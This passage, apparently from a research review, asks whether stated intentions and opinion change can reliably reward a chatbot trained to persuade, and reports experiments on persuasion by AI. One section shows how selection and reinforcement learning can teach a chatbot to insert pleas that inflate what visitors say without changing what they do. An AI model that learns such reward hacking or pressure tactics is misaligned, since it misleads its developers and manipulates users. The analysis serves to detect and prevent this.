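- *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. The cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the effect varied a good deal.
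- In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. The treatment effects did not change, and even paying people to conform did not reliably produce demand effects.
- *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers 2,254 people.

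In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from the existing evidence that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good experimental design normally deals with them.

This is reassuring about ordinary surveys, in which hints about the purpose are faint and similar for everyone. If the wording of the questionnaire suggests that the newspaper wants a yes, all visitors see that wording, and it should raise all their answers by a similar amount. But the pitch can contain a much stronger hint. "It would mean a lot to us if you said yes" is very close to the open request, and a chatbot can learn to write it solely because it raises stated answers.

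The figure of 0.6 is the difference between people asked to do more and people asked to do less, so a single request might produce about half that, or 0.3 standard deviations. This is still nearly half the 0.66 rise in intentions in the experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected. The effect may be larger for stated intentions, because participants in these tasks were mostly acting, and it is probably easier to be obliging when predicting what you will do next month.

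*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* comes closest to the situation of two competing pitches. Researchers compared pairs of conditions and deliberately pushed participants' answers up in one and down in the other. This never removed or reversed a real difference, but in the larger online samples it sometimes created a false difference where there was no real one. A developer faces the same risk when two pitches are equally effective but one makes it plainer which answer the newspaper would like.

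### Questions that change behaviour

The biases above make an answer differ from later behaviour. Asking the question can also change that behaviour, which tends to make stated intentions look more accurate than they are.

In the second stage of Sherman's experiment, he gave people a real request to volunteer. Of those who had earlier predicted whether they would agree, 31% did, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction. Asking for a prediction had made people more likely to volunteer, so following only the people surveyed would understate the error in their predictions. The 48% who predicted they would agree was 17 percentage points above the rate among people who had been surveyed, but 44 points above the rate among people who had not.

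Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 published tests and found that asking people whether they intended or expected to do something increased that behaviour by d = 0.24 on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who answered such a question then did more of the behaviour than 59% of those who did not. The true average could be lower if researchers were less likely to publish tests that found no effect. Effects were larger for socially desirable behaviours, for easy ones and among students.

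Why this happens is still unclear. The question may bring a person's attitude to mind, so that she acts on it more consistently. Other possible explanations are that people feel uncomfortable about breaking a prediction, or that imagining an act makes it easier to do. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these, but their test of the first was indirect. Too few studies had measured how readily attitudes came to mind, so they instead multiplied the share of people who returned the questionnaire by independent ratings of how favourable those people's attitudes probably were.

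Asking about a behaviour can also reduce it, as happened among people with negative attitudes in some studies that Wood and colleagues review. If a question makes supporters more likely to act and opponents less likely, it strengthens the link between intentions and behaviour even when the total stays the same. Suppose that half of the newspaper's visitors like the paper and half do not. Without a survey, 8% of those who like it subscribe, as do 4% of those who don't. With one, the figures are 9.2% and 2.8%. Overall, 6% subscribe in both cases, but the survey makes the gap between the two groups 60% larger, and the correlation between liking the paper and subscribing grows by the same proportion.

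Asking people about their intentions can strengthen the link between those intentions and their later behaviour, an effect Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) call self-generated validity. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* used surveyed consumers' answers to estimate what similar unsurveyed consumers would have said, and then compared both groups' purchases. Across three large field studies, the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among the surveyed consumers.

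This affects almost every study that checks intentions against behaviour, because researchers normally know the intentions only of people they have asked. The average correlation of .53 between intention and behaviour comes from such people. If the inflation that Chandon and colleagues found applied to it in full, the figure for people who were never asked would be

$$\frac{0.53}{1.58} \approx 0.34.$$

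This is only a rough illustration, because their result concerns purchases and the .53 covers all kinds of behaviour. But it fits the newspaper well, since the newspaper would validate its question on surveyed visitors and then use the chatbot mostly on visitors who never see a survey. In an article for MarketingProfs, Chandon and colleagues recommend keeping a control sample of consumers who do not get the question. They also warn that when people feel positive about a product, forecasts based on surveyed consumers overstate how many unsurveyed consumers will buy it.

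A message could enlarge this effect or reverse it. A pitch that leaves a visitor feeling favourable, followed at once by a question, may fix the feeling in place in a way that the pitch alone would not. A visibly commercial motive can do the opposite. Williams and colleagues asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty food, in the coming week. Some saw the bare question, some saw the name of a professional medical or dental body below it, and some saw the name of an invented trade group that stood to profit. A week later, 205 students reported how often they had done each. These are the average numbers of times:

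| | No question about it | Question alone | Professional body | Trade group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flossed | 6.41 | 10.00 | 8.30 | 1.75 |
| Ate fatty food | 4.33 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 3.74 |

The question alone increased flossing and reduced consumption of fatty food. When the trade group's name was attached, the effect on fatty food was no longer significant, and students reported flossing far less than those who had not been asked about it. It is hard to believe that one line of text caused changes this large, especially when the average effect is 0.24. The students also reported their own habits and could have slanted their answers. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size, as people may resist a question they see as an attempt to sell them something.

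A newspaper that asks its own visitors whether they will subscribe looks more like the trade group than a neutral researcher, and a pushy pitch would make its interest more obvious. Asking the question could therefore affect behaviour differently after different pitches. To find out, the newspaper would have to randomly choose which visitors to ask after each pitch, then compare subscription rates between those who were asked and those who weren't.

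## Can a biased answer still pick the more effective message?

A biased answer can still pick the more effective message if the bias is about the same for every message. If the bias is larger for one message than for another, the less effective message can score higher.

To separate the two kinds of bias, write a message's average stated score as

$$\text{stated score} = a + b \times \text{true effect} + \text{message-specific error}.$$

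The true effect is the message's persuasive effect on behaviour, such as the extra percentage points of visitors who subscribe.

- $a$ is the average score people would give after a message that did nothing. Any overstatement that visitors make whatever they have read is part of $a$.
- $b$ is how many points the stated score rises for each point of true effect. If people's answers exaggerate every real difference between pitches, $b$ is large.
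- The message-specific error is whatever moves the answers to one message without moving behaviour, such as a plea that visitors find awkward to refuse. It averages zero across messages, because any shared part belongs in $a$.

Write $S$ for the stated score, $T$ for the true effect and $e$ for the error. For two messages A and B,

$$S_A - S_B = b\,(T_A - T_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

The constant $a$ cancels out. A positive factor $b$ doesn't change which message scores highest, so it doesn't affect best-of-n selection. In penalised reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as changing the drift penalty's weight, $\beta$. If answers double every difference between messages, the chatbot trains as though the developer had halved $\beta$, and the developer can correct this by doubling $\beta$.

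The errors can make the less effective message win. Suppose a pitch that describes the newspaper's contents raises subscriptions by 1.2 percentage points, and a pitch about duty to one's town raises them by 0.7. With $b = 2$, the first should lead by one point on visitors' stated chance of subscribing. But if the pitch about duty makes visitors overstate their chances by three points more than the first pitch does, it wins by two points, and the chatbot learns to use the less effective pitch.

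Surveying more visitors would reduce the random noise in each average but not the bias, because the new visitors would feel the same pressure to say yes to the civic appeal.

How often the errors change the winner depends on their size relative to the real differences between messages. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, the message-level correlation between stated scores and true effects is

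$$\rho = \frac{b\,\sigma_T}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the true effects and of the errors across messages. The same question can therefore rank messages well when some are much better than others, and badly when all are about as good.

### Why a correlation between people cannot settle it

Researchers who test health campaigns have long chosen between messages by asking people how persuasive each one is. They often defend the practice with individual-level correlations. In the widely cited meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) found an average correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes across 40 results, after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that such ratings are useful for testing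 messages before a campaign.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, has argued that correlations of this kind are irrelevant to the choice between messages. He illustrates this with invented scores for twelve people, four for each of three messages. The first number in each pair is a person's rating of the message, and the second measures how far the message persuaded them.

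| Message | Scores (rating, persuasion) | Average rating | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (78, 82), (68, 72), (58, 62), (48, 52) | 63 | 67 |

Ratings and persuasion correlate at .96 across the twelve people but at −1 across the three messages, so anyone who picked the message with the highest ratings would pick the least persuasive one.

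This can happen because the people differ far more than the messages. Scores for a single message span 30 points, but the average scores of the best and worst messages are only four points apart, and differences between messages account for about 2% of the variation in either score. If the ratings had ranked the three messages correctly and everything else had stayed the same, the individual-level correlation would have been 1.00 instead of .96.

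Ratings and later behaviour can correlate across people even when no message has any effect. O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect how ready a person already is to change. Smokers who have set a date for quitting tend to find anti-smoking advertisements convincing, while committed smokers find them stupid. Six months later, more of the first group have quit, regardless of whether the advertisements had any effect. Several studies fit this account. Smokers who already wanted or planned to quit rated anti-smoking messages more highly, as did people who had already had the HPV vaccine when rating messages promoting it. Similarly, loyal readers of a newspaper might praise all its sales pitches and also subscribe more often.

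O'Keefe himself made this mistake in 2018, when he wrote that a strong correlation in data pooled across messages was a sign that ratings would identify the more effective message. He later called that reasoning simply wrong. Some studies that researchers cite in support of ratings could not have compared messages. In one, every participant saw the same three advertisements and booklet about HIV testing. In another, each smoker saw four advertisements drawn from a set of 100 before stating an intention to quit, so the study could not show which of the four had affected that intention.

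The correlation of .53 between intentions and behaviour has the same limitation. The invented scores show that a good individual-level correlation can occur alongside a bad ranking of messages, but not how often this happens. Finding that out takes studies that measure several messages on both scales.

### Ratings of persuasiveness are a weak guide

O'Keefe's 2018 review collected such studies. In 151 comparisons between two messages, the higher-rated message was also the more persuasive in 58% of cases, which he reported as not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. He also calculated the rank-order correlation between messages' ratings and their measured persuasiveness in each of 35 studies. The average was −.05, effectively zero.

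The review drew three replies in the same journal. Joseph Cappella argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Noar, Barker and Yzer stressed how much the studies differed in their questions and designs, and called for more research. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, pointed to campaigns that had worked. But a successful campaign is weak evidence that perceived effectiveness picks the more effective message, because it shows only that the chosen advertisements were better than no campaign, and the rejected ones might have done better.

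The objection about differing questions is stronger. People can rate a message itself ("This message is convincing") or its effect on them ("This message discourages me from wanting to smoke"). In *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020) collected both kinds of rating from 703 American smokers who had carried messages on their cigarette packs for three weeks, some about chemicals in smoke and some about litter. The two ratings were closely related (r = .82). In a model that included both, ratings of the effect on oneself were associated with stubbing out cigarettes early, forgoing them and trying to quit, while ratings of the message were associated with paying attention to it.

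A developer who can ask only one such question should therefore probably ask about the visitor's own plans. But Baig and colleagues compared smokers with one another, using answers from a single visit, so O'Keefe's alternative explanation fully applies. Smokers who already want to quit are likely to say that the message discourages them from smoking.

Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, come closer to a real test. They randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch vaping prevention advertisements or control videos over three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings at the first visit and left viewers less susceptible to vaping at the last. Viewers' ratings of the videos' effect on them statistically accounted for the whole difference in susceptibility, while their ratings of the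 message accounted for only a small part. The ratings put the two sets of videos in the right order, but the control videos were not competing anti-vaping advertisements, so the comparison was as easy as predicting that a newspaper's chatbot would sell more subscriptions than an unrelated video.

Who answers the question can also bias ratings. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, 195 people rated messages that urged screening for colorectal cancer. Ratings were too low among people under 50, who were not the target audience, and became too high as the question asked about a more abstract person. If people of all ages rate every message and answer the same question, this bias is mostly the same for each message. If younger people rate one message and older people rate another, the bias creates a difference between the messages' ratings.

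### Measured changes in attitudes and intentions do better

Stated answers look much more useful when researchers measure what a message changed instead of asking people to judge it. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) reviewed 317 studies of 22 message variations, each a choice between two ways of making the same case, such as describing the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

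His two results are compatible because they concern different measurements. To rate how convincing a pitch is, a visitor has to judge what would persuade her or people like her, and she may not know. To measure a change in intention, the newspaper randomly shows one pitch to some visitors and another to the rest, then asks everyone only how likely they are to subscribe. Visitors don't have to know why they gave that answer. Random assignment also keeps their existing readiness to subscribe from favouring either pitch.

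O'Keefe found effects of similar size on intentions and behaviour, but Webb and Sheeran found that behaviour changed only about half as much as intention. This difference may be partly because Webb and Sheeran included only treatments that had raised intentions, which favours studies where the measured rise was large partly by luck. The treatments they reviewed also included much more than messages, and they compared them with control groups, whereas O'Keefe compared messages with one another.

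Ranking messages is still hard when they differ little in effectiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) examined meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies of 30 message variations. The better version's average advantage was typically r = .10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. This is the gap between two versions, both of which may be highly persuasive.

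The advantage was also inconsistent. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 95% prediction intervals, which give the range where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, whereas confidence intervals give the likely range of the average effect. The prediction intervals typically ran from negative to positive, even when the conditions of use were specified, so a style that wins on average can lose in the next study. A newspaper therefore has to compare the specific pitches its chatbot will use, rather than rely on a general finding that stories sell better than statistics. If two pitches differ by 0.2 standard deviations, a small message-specific error could change which one appears more effective.

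A chatbot's replies may differ from one another more than these messages did, since researchers usually try to vary only one feature at a time. Larger differences would make good replies easier to identify. However, the errors could also vary more, because a chatbot can write anything, including things that distort the answers.

### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Experiments on hypothetical bias usually measure the bias in the level of people's answers, which is the wrong quantity for choosing between messages. Fitzgerald (2026) points out in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that anyone studying the effect of a treatment needs to know whether hypothetical stakes change that effect. The bias in the level and the bias in the treatment effect can differ in size and even in sign.

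In slightly changed notation, his model is

$$Y = c_0 + c_1 D + c_2 H + c_3 (D \times H),$$

where $Y$ is the average outcome, $D$ is 1 for one message and 0 for the other, and $H$ is 1 for a hypothetical choice and 0 for a real one. The difference between the messages is $c_1$ when choices are real and $c_1 + c_3$ when they are hypothetical. So hypothetical choices pick the wrong message only if $c_3$ has the opposite sign to $c_1$ and is larger. If people saw the two messages equally often, the usual comparison of averages estimates $c_2 + c_3/2$, and no amount of data on that sum will reveal $c_3$ by itself.

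Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and something else. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, an earlier version of the paper, gives these estimates, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Task | What the researchers varied | Bias in the average answer | Bias in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
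| Sharing five euros | "Give" or "take" wording | +9.3 points (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
| Buying yogurt | Virtual-reality shop or not | +18.2 points (4.0) | +4.9 points (8.0) |
| Answering numerical questions | Each extra point on an arbitrary starting number | +6.0 points (2.3) | +0.02 points (0.07) |

In the first experiment, by Ceccato and colleagues, participants divided five euros between their own envelope and a stranger's. The money started in their own envelope in the "give" version and in the stranger's in the "take" version. If about half saw each version, the estimates imply that people overstated their generosity by about 14 percentage points under the "take" wording and by less than 5 under the "give" wording. A small change in presentation seems to have tripled the bias, but the estimate is imprecise and its 95% interval just includes zero.

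The yogurt experiment has a large bias in the level and no clear bias in the effect. Hypothetical shoppers were 18 percentage points more likely to buy. This overstatement may have been about the same in the virtual shop as elsewhere, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +21 points. In the third row, the two biases are on different scales. Each extra point on the starting number changed the bias by 0.02 points, so a 50-point change would alter it by about one point, compared with an average bias of six points.

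The three experiments do not show how often hypothetical choices reverse a ranking. Fitzgerald found few studies that could, partly because such studies need many participants. He notes that detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect can take eight times as many people as detecting the main effect itself. Yet when hypothetical and real choices show no difference in level, researchers often take this as a reason not to use real stakes. Of 46 articles that cited two papers with that finding, 15 used them to justify data from purely hypothetical experiments.

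He also warns against comparing stated effects from some studies with real effects from others. Economists, for instance, use real payments more often than psychologists do and recruit different students. O'Keefe's 2021 review avoids this problem by comparing outcomes within the same study.

*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) tests wording and other nudges on a larger scale. The researchers took five field studies from different areas of life and wrote four styles of hypothetical scenario for each, for a total of 20 experiments with 16,114 people. The scenarios nearly always got the direction of the real effect right, but their estimates of its size varied widely. Knowing the direction is enough to decide whether a pitch is better than nothing, but choosing between two pitches that both work requires knowing which effect is larger,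 which the scenarios did not estimate reliably.

Stated choices closely matched real votes in a Swiss study. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received a description of each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, asked people from the same population to judge hypothetical applicants described by the same kinds of attributes. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of the attributes were, on average, within about two percentage points of those in the real votes. This is good evidence that survey answers can preserve relative effects. But a referendum vote costs no money and, like a survey answer, mostly expresses an opinion, so it is closer to a stated answer than a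 purchase is.

In vaccination trials, however, messages' effects on intentions have differed from their effects on uptake. Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges accelerate COVID-19 vaccinations*, tested text-message reminders on patients of a Californian health system. Reminders worked better when they made patients feel that a dose already belonged to them, and adding a video to counter vaccine hesitancy brought no detectable further gain. The researchers' online studies of intentions, with 3,181 people, gave a different pattern of results from the field trial. Saccardo and colleagues (2024) again found that intentions and uptake disagreed in trials of booster reminders. Forgetting may be part of the reason, because a reminder helps people who already intend to get vaccinated, and a question about intentions does not measure that help.

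The clearest reversal is in a study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, which Fitzgerald cites. People who said they wanted to be vaccinated were much more likely to get vaccinated. Yet offering a donation as an incentive significantly lowered people's stated willingness and significantly raised actual vaccination, the same pattern as in O'Keefe's invented example. A developer who rewarded stated willingness would have trained a model to stop mentioning the donation.

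The field evidence therefore supports using measured intentions as a first filter, particularly for separating effective messages from ineffective ones. It gives less reason to trust intentions when the messages are similarly effective, or when one of them helps people act without changing what they want.

### What a weak signal is worth

Even the 58% accuracy of persuasiveness ratings could be useful to a developer who can generate many candidate messages. To estimate how useful, suppose that stated scores and true effects follow a joint bell curve across messages, with correlation $\rho$. The differences between two randomly chosen messages then have the same correlation, and the stated scores pick the better one with probability

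$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If this is 58%, then $\rho = \sin(0.08\pi) \approx .25$, and ratings would account for about 6% ($\rho^2$) of the variation in messages' true effects.

Best-of-n selection turns this correlation into a gain. The highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer selects on stated scores, the true effect rises by only a fraction $\rho$ of that:

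$$\text{average gain} = 1.63\,\rho \approx 0.41$$

standard deviations of the true effect. Other correlations give these results:

| Message-level correlation | Picks the better of two | Gain from best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| .25 | 58% | 0.41 |
| .50 | 67% | 0.81 |
| .75 | 77% | 1.22 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.63 |

Suppose the newspaper's chatbot writes pitches that raise subscriptions by 1.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 pitches using a signal with $\rho = .25$ would raise the average to 1.4 points, while a perfect signal would raise it to 2.0.

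The weak signal is attractive mainly because it is quick to obtain. If the newspaper could measure the true effects of two candidates perfectly, sending the better one would gain 0.56 standard deviations. To gain as much using ratings, it would have to choose from about 50 candidates. A reward model can score 50 candidates in moments, while measuring the effects of even two pitches on subscriptions takes a great many visitors.

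The value of .25 is very uncertain. If the 151 comparisons were independent, a 95% interval around 58% would run from about 50% to 66%, which corresponds to correlations from about zero to .48. The average rank-order correlation of −.05 in the same review suggests that the true value is near the bottom of that range. The two estimates may differ partly because a study with many messages supplies many pairs but only one correlation.

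Random noise, however, lowers the estimate. When two messages are almost equally effective, chance largely determines which one does better in an experiment, and no signal could predict the result. Messages often differ little, so ratings may track true effects somewhat better than 58% suggests. Measured changes in intention should track them better than ratings do, but O'Keefe's 2021 finding of similar relative effects does not directly give a value of $\rho$ for individual messages.

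### Stronger selection favours the error

Choosing the pitch with the highest stated score favours large errors as well as large true effects. With $\rho = .25$ and $b = 1$, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, almost four times the 0.5 points for the true effects. The winner among 12 candidates would beat the average pitch by 3.3 points on stated chance of subscribing, but only 0.2 points of that would be extra subscriptions. The other 3.1 would be error, so a newspaper that looked only at the stated scores would greatly overestimate the pitch.

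As long as the bell-curve assumption holds, the true effect keeps rising slowly as selection gets stronger. Real messages can break the assumption, because any pitch can persuade only a limited number of visitors to pay, but a plea can raise the stated intentions of people who were never going to subscribe.

Suppose one candidate in 100 says "It would mean a lot to us if you said yes." Visitors oblige, so it always gets the highest stated score, but it raises subscriptions by only 0.2 points. The other 99 behave as before. This is what happens as the number of candidates grows:

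| Candidates | How often visitors get the plea | Average rise in subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.19 points |
| 12 | 11% | 1.27 points |
| 100 | 63% | 0.68 points |
| 500 | 99% | 0.21 points |

Choosing from 12 candidates helps slightly. Choosing from 100 does more harm than sending a random pitch, even though the stated scores keep improving.

Testing the signal beforehand might not reveal the problem. A random sample of 50 pitches has a 61% chance of containing no pleas, in which case the newspaper would calculate a correlation of about .25 and have no reason to suspect a problem. Reinforcement learning can reach the same point faster, because each round makes high-scoring replies more common, so the next round starts with more pleas. Once almost every reply contains one, the remaining differences in stated scores may reflect how forceful each plea is, and $\rho$ can fall to zero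 or below.

The newspaper would therefore have to measure the correlation again on the messages its trained chatbot writes. It could save versions of the chatbot from different stages of training, randomly assign visitors to them, and compare both stated intentions and subscriptions. If a later version scores higher on intentions but sells no more subscriptions than an earlier one, the extra training has mostly taught it to change what visitors say they intend to do.

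## When AI changes people's opinions, does their behaviour change too?

In experiments so far, when a conversation with an AI model changed people's opinions, it usually changed their behaviour too, at least for small acts a few minutes later. But the approaches that change opinions most don't reliably change behaviour most. Until 2026 almost nobody could check this, because nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measured only opinions.

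### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The researchers assigned each participant a real petition on, for example, nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs or facial recognition. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it before and after chatting with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade the treatment group to sign, and discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics, with the control group.

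The researchers then asked participants whether they wanted to sign. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed. Signing took more effort than a single click but cost no money.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Other behaviours changed less. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of a cash bonus, or about eight pence. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave the money they had raised with it instead of switching to another charity. In a tedious task that raised money with each click, they made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100,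 and this effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

Opinions and behaviour both moved in the intended direction, compared with no persuasion. A developer training a model also needs to know which way of persuading works best, and the two measures gave different results on that question.

### A good approach for opinions got the fewest signatures

The second experiment compared eight approaches, with about 1,000 people each. In the first seven, the model either gave facts about the issue, gave evidence that individual acts make a difference, appealed to emotion, helped people plan when and how to act, described them as the kind of person who acts on their values, led them through increasingly specific commitments, or asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. In the eighth, the model could combine any of these.

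Facts about the issue were among the best ways to raise support, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments with 76,977 people. But they raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight approaches. The combined approach raised it by 23.7, planning by 21.2 and step-by-step commitments by 20.6. The first experiment found a similar but weaker pattern. Facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for approaches drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two raised signing about equally, by 12 and 13 points.

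Choosing the issue facts approach for its effect on opinions would have led to a signing rate 3.5 points below that of the average approach. That is a real loss, but even the worst approach worked well. Discarding approaches that failed to change opinions would also have been a mistake. The effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were indistinguishable from zero, but all eight approaches clearly raised signing.

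### How strong is the evidence that the two are unrelated?

The first experiment had 15 conditions, with five AI models each used in three kinds of conversation. Across these conditions, the message-level correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was r = .05. Across the eight approaches in the second experiment, it was .18.

Both figures are imprecise because there are so few conditions. Their approximate 95% intervals run from −.47 to .55 and from −.60 to .79. Combining the two experiments gives a correlation of about .09, with an interval from −.37 to .51. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the approach that changes opinions more would also lead to more signing in 53% of comparisons between two approaches, with a range of 38% to 67% across the interval. Opinion change is therefore unlikely to be an excellent guide to signing in this setting, but it could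 be a modestly useful one. Even the combined interval is probably too narrow, because the 15 conditions reuse the same five models and three kinds of conversation and so are not independent tests.

A correlation can also be low because the approaches were about equally good at getting signatures, and the first experiment may have this problem. Each condition had about 430 people, so the standard error of its signing rate was up to 2.4 percentage points, which is large compared with the one-point difference between issue facts and random approaches.

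The second experiment is less vulnerable. The test for differences between its eight approaches gave a statistic of 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7. Roughly two thirds of the variation in the measured signing effects was therefore real:

$$\frac{22.4 - 7}{22.4} \approx 0.69.$$

Noise of this size would reduce a perfect correlation to about √0.69 ≈ .83, so it can't by itself explain a correlation of .18. The second experiment's main weakness is that it has only eight data points.

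Another result from Hackenburg and colleagues makes the absence of a relationship more believable. They asked participants how much they had learned from the conversation. In conditions where people said they had learned more, support rose more (r = .87 in the first experiment and .85 in the second), but signing did not (−.15 and −.16). The same 15 conditions were enough to detect a strong relationship with opinions, and the 95% interval for signing, from −.61 to .39, is well below .87. However, people rated both learning and support shortly after the chat, so a general sense that it had gone well could have raised both ratings.

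### Changing opponents' minds and mobilising supporters

The conversations changed opinions mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether this difference arose only because supporters' ratings had no room to rise, and concluded that it did not.

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. A person who opposes a petition may move from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale of support and still have no reason to sign. A supporter may sign after a reminder that it takes one minute, with no change of opinion.

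The same thing could easily happen to the newspaper. Suppose that half of its visitors are sceptics and half are admirers who have never got round to subscribing. One pitch describes the paper's best investigations. The other helps visitors choose a plan and complete the form. These are invented effects, with opinions on a 100-point scale and subscriptions in percentage points:

| | Opinion: sceptics | Opinion: admirers | Opinion: average | Subscriptions: sceptics | Subscriptions: admirers | Subscriptions: average |
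|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | +12 | +2 | +7 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Help with the form | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +1.6 |

A reward based on average opinion would strongly favour the investigations, while a reward based on subscriptions would favour the help with the form. The opinions are accurate, but they don't measure whether people subscribe. Average opinion change counts a sceptic's move from 20 to 30 as much as an admirer's move from 80 to 90, although the sceptic is still far from subscribing. Average intentions have a similar problem, because in the exercise survey a step at the bottom of the scale corresponded to a smaller difference in behaviour than a step at the top.

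### Can O'Keefe's finding also be right?

O'Keefe's 2021 review found that the relative effectiveness of messages was much the same whether studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The petition experiments seem to contradict this. (Curiously, Hackenburg and colleagues cite O'Keefe's review and the Swiss citizenship study among the evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, although both mostly found that they did.)

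Several differences could reconcile the two results. O'Keefe compared the average advantage of one type of message over another, such as gain-framed over loss-framed, on attitudes and on behaviour. Both averages can be small and similar even if individual messages rank differently on the two outcomes. His messages also made the same case in different ways, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared making a case with other techniques, such as forming a plan or extracting a commitment, which are meant to help people act and may not change their opinions. If that is the explanation, opinion change should predict behaviour better when all the candidate messages are arguments than when some of them make it easier to act.

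The review also covered intentions, whereas the petition experiments compared signing only with support. A rating of "How likely are you to sign this now?" might have followed signing much more closely than support did, particularly for the planning and commitment approaches. Finally, the petition results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate correlation. An experiment that measured opinion, intention and signing after several dozen approaches would show which of these explanations is right.

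### Raising money for charity

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, first on opinions and then on donations. In one experiment on opinions, 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm shifted people's agreement with policy statements by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral conversation. The AI models shifted agreement by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

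For the donation experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Members of the public chatted by text with either a canvasser or an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

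The AI therefore beat the canvassers on both opinions and donations, so choosing between them on opinions alone would have given the right answer. But this was an easy comparison because the gap was large on both measures. The AI also used different approaches for the two jobs. It gave facts about the issue when trying to change opinions, and facts about what a donation achieves when trying to raise money. The researchers chose the second approach because it had worked in earlier research on behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a model trained to change opinions would also be good at fundraising.

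The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium. In the experiments on opinions, AI replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. They did not slow it down in the donation experiment, so some of its lead there may also come from how much it can write.

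Asking people what had influenced them was not very informative. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate their conversation partner on seven possible reasons for giving, including emotion, planning and anticipated regret. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may just have given high ratings for every reason.

### What remained months later

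In September 2026, the same researchers contacted the participants again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people responded, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

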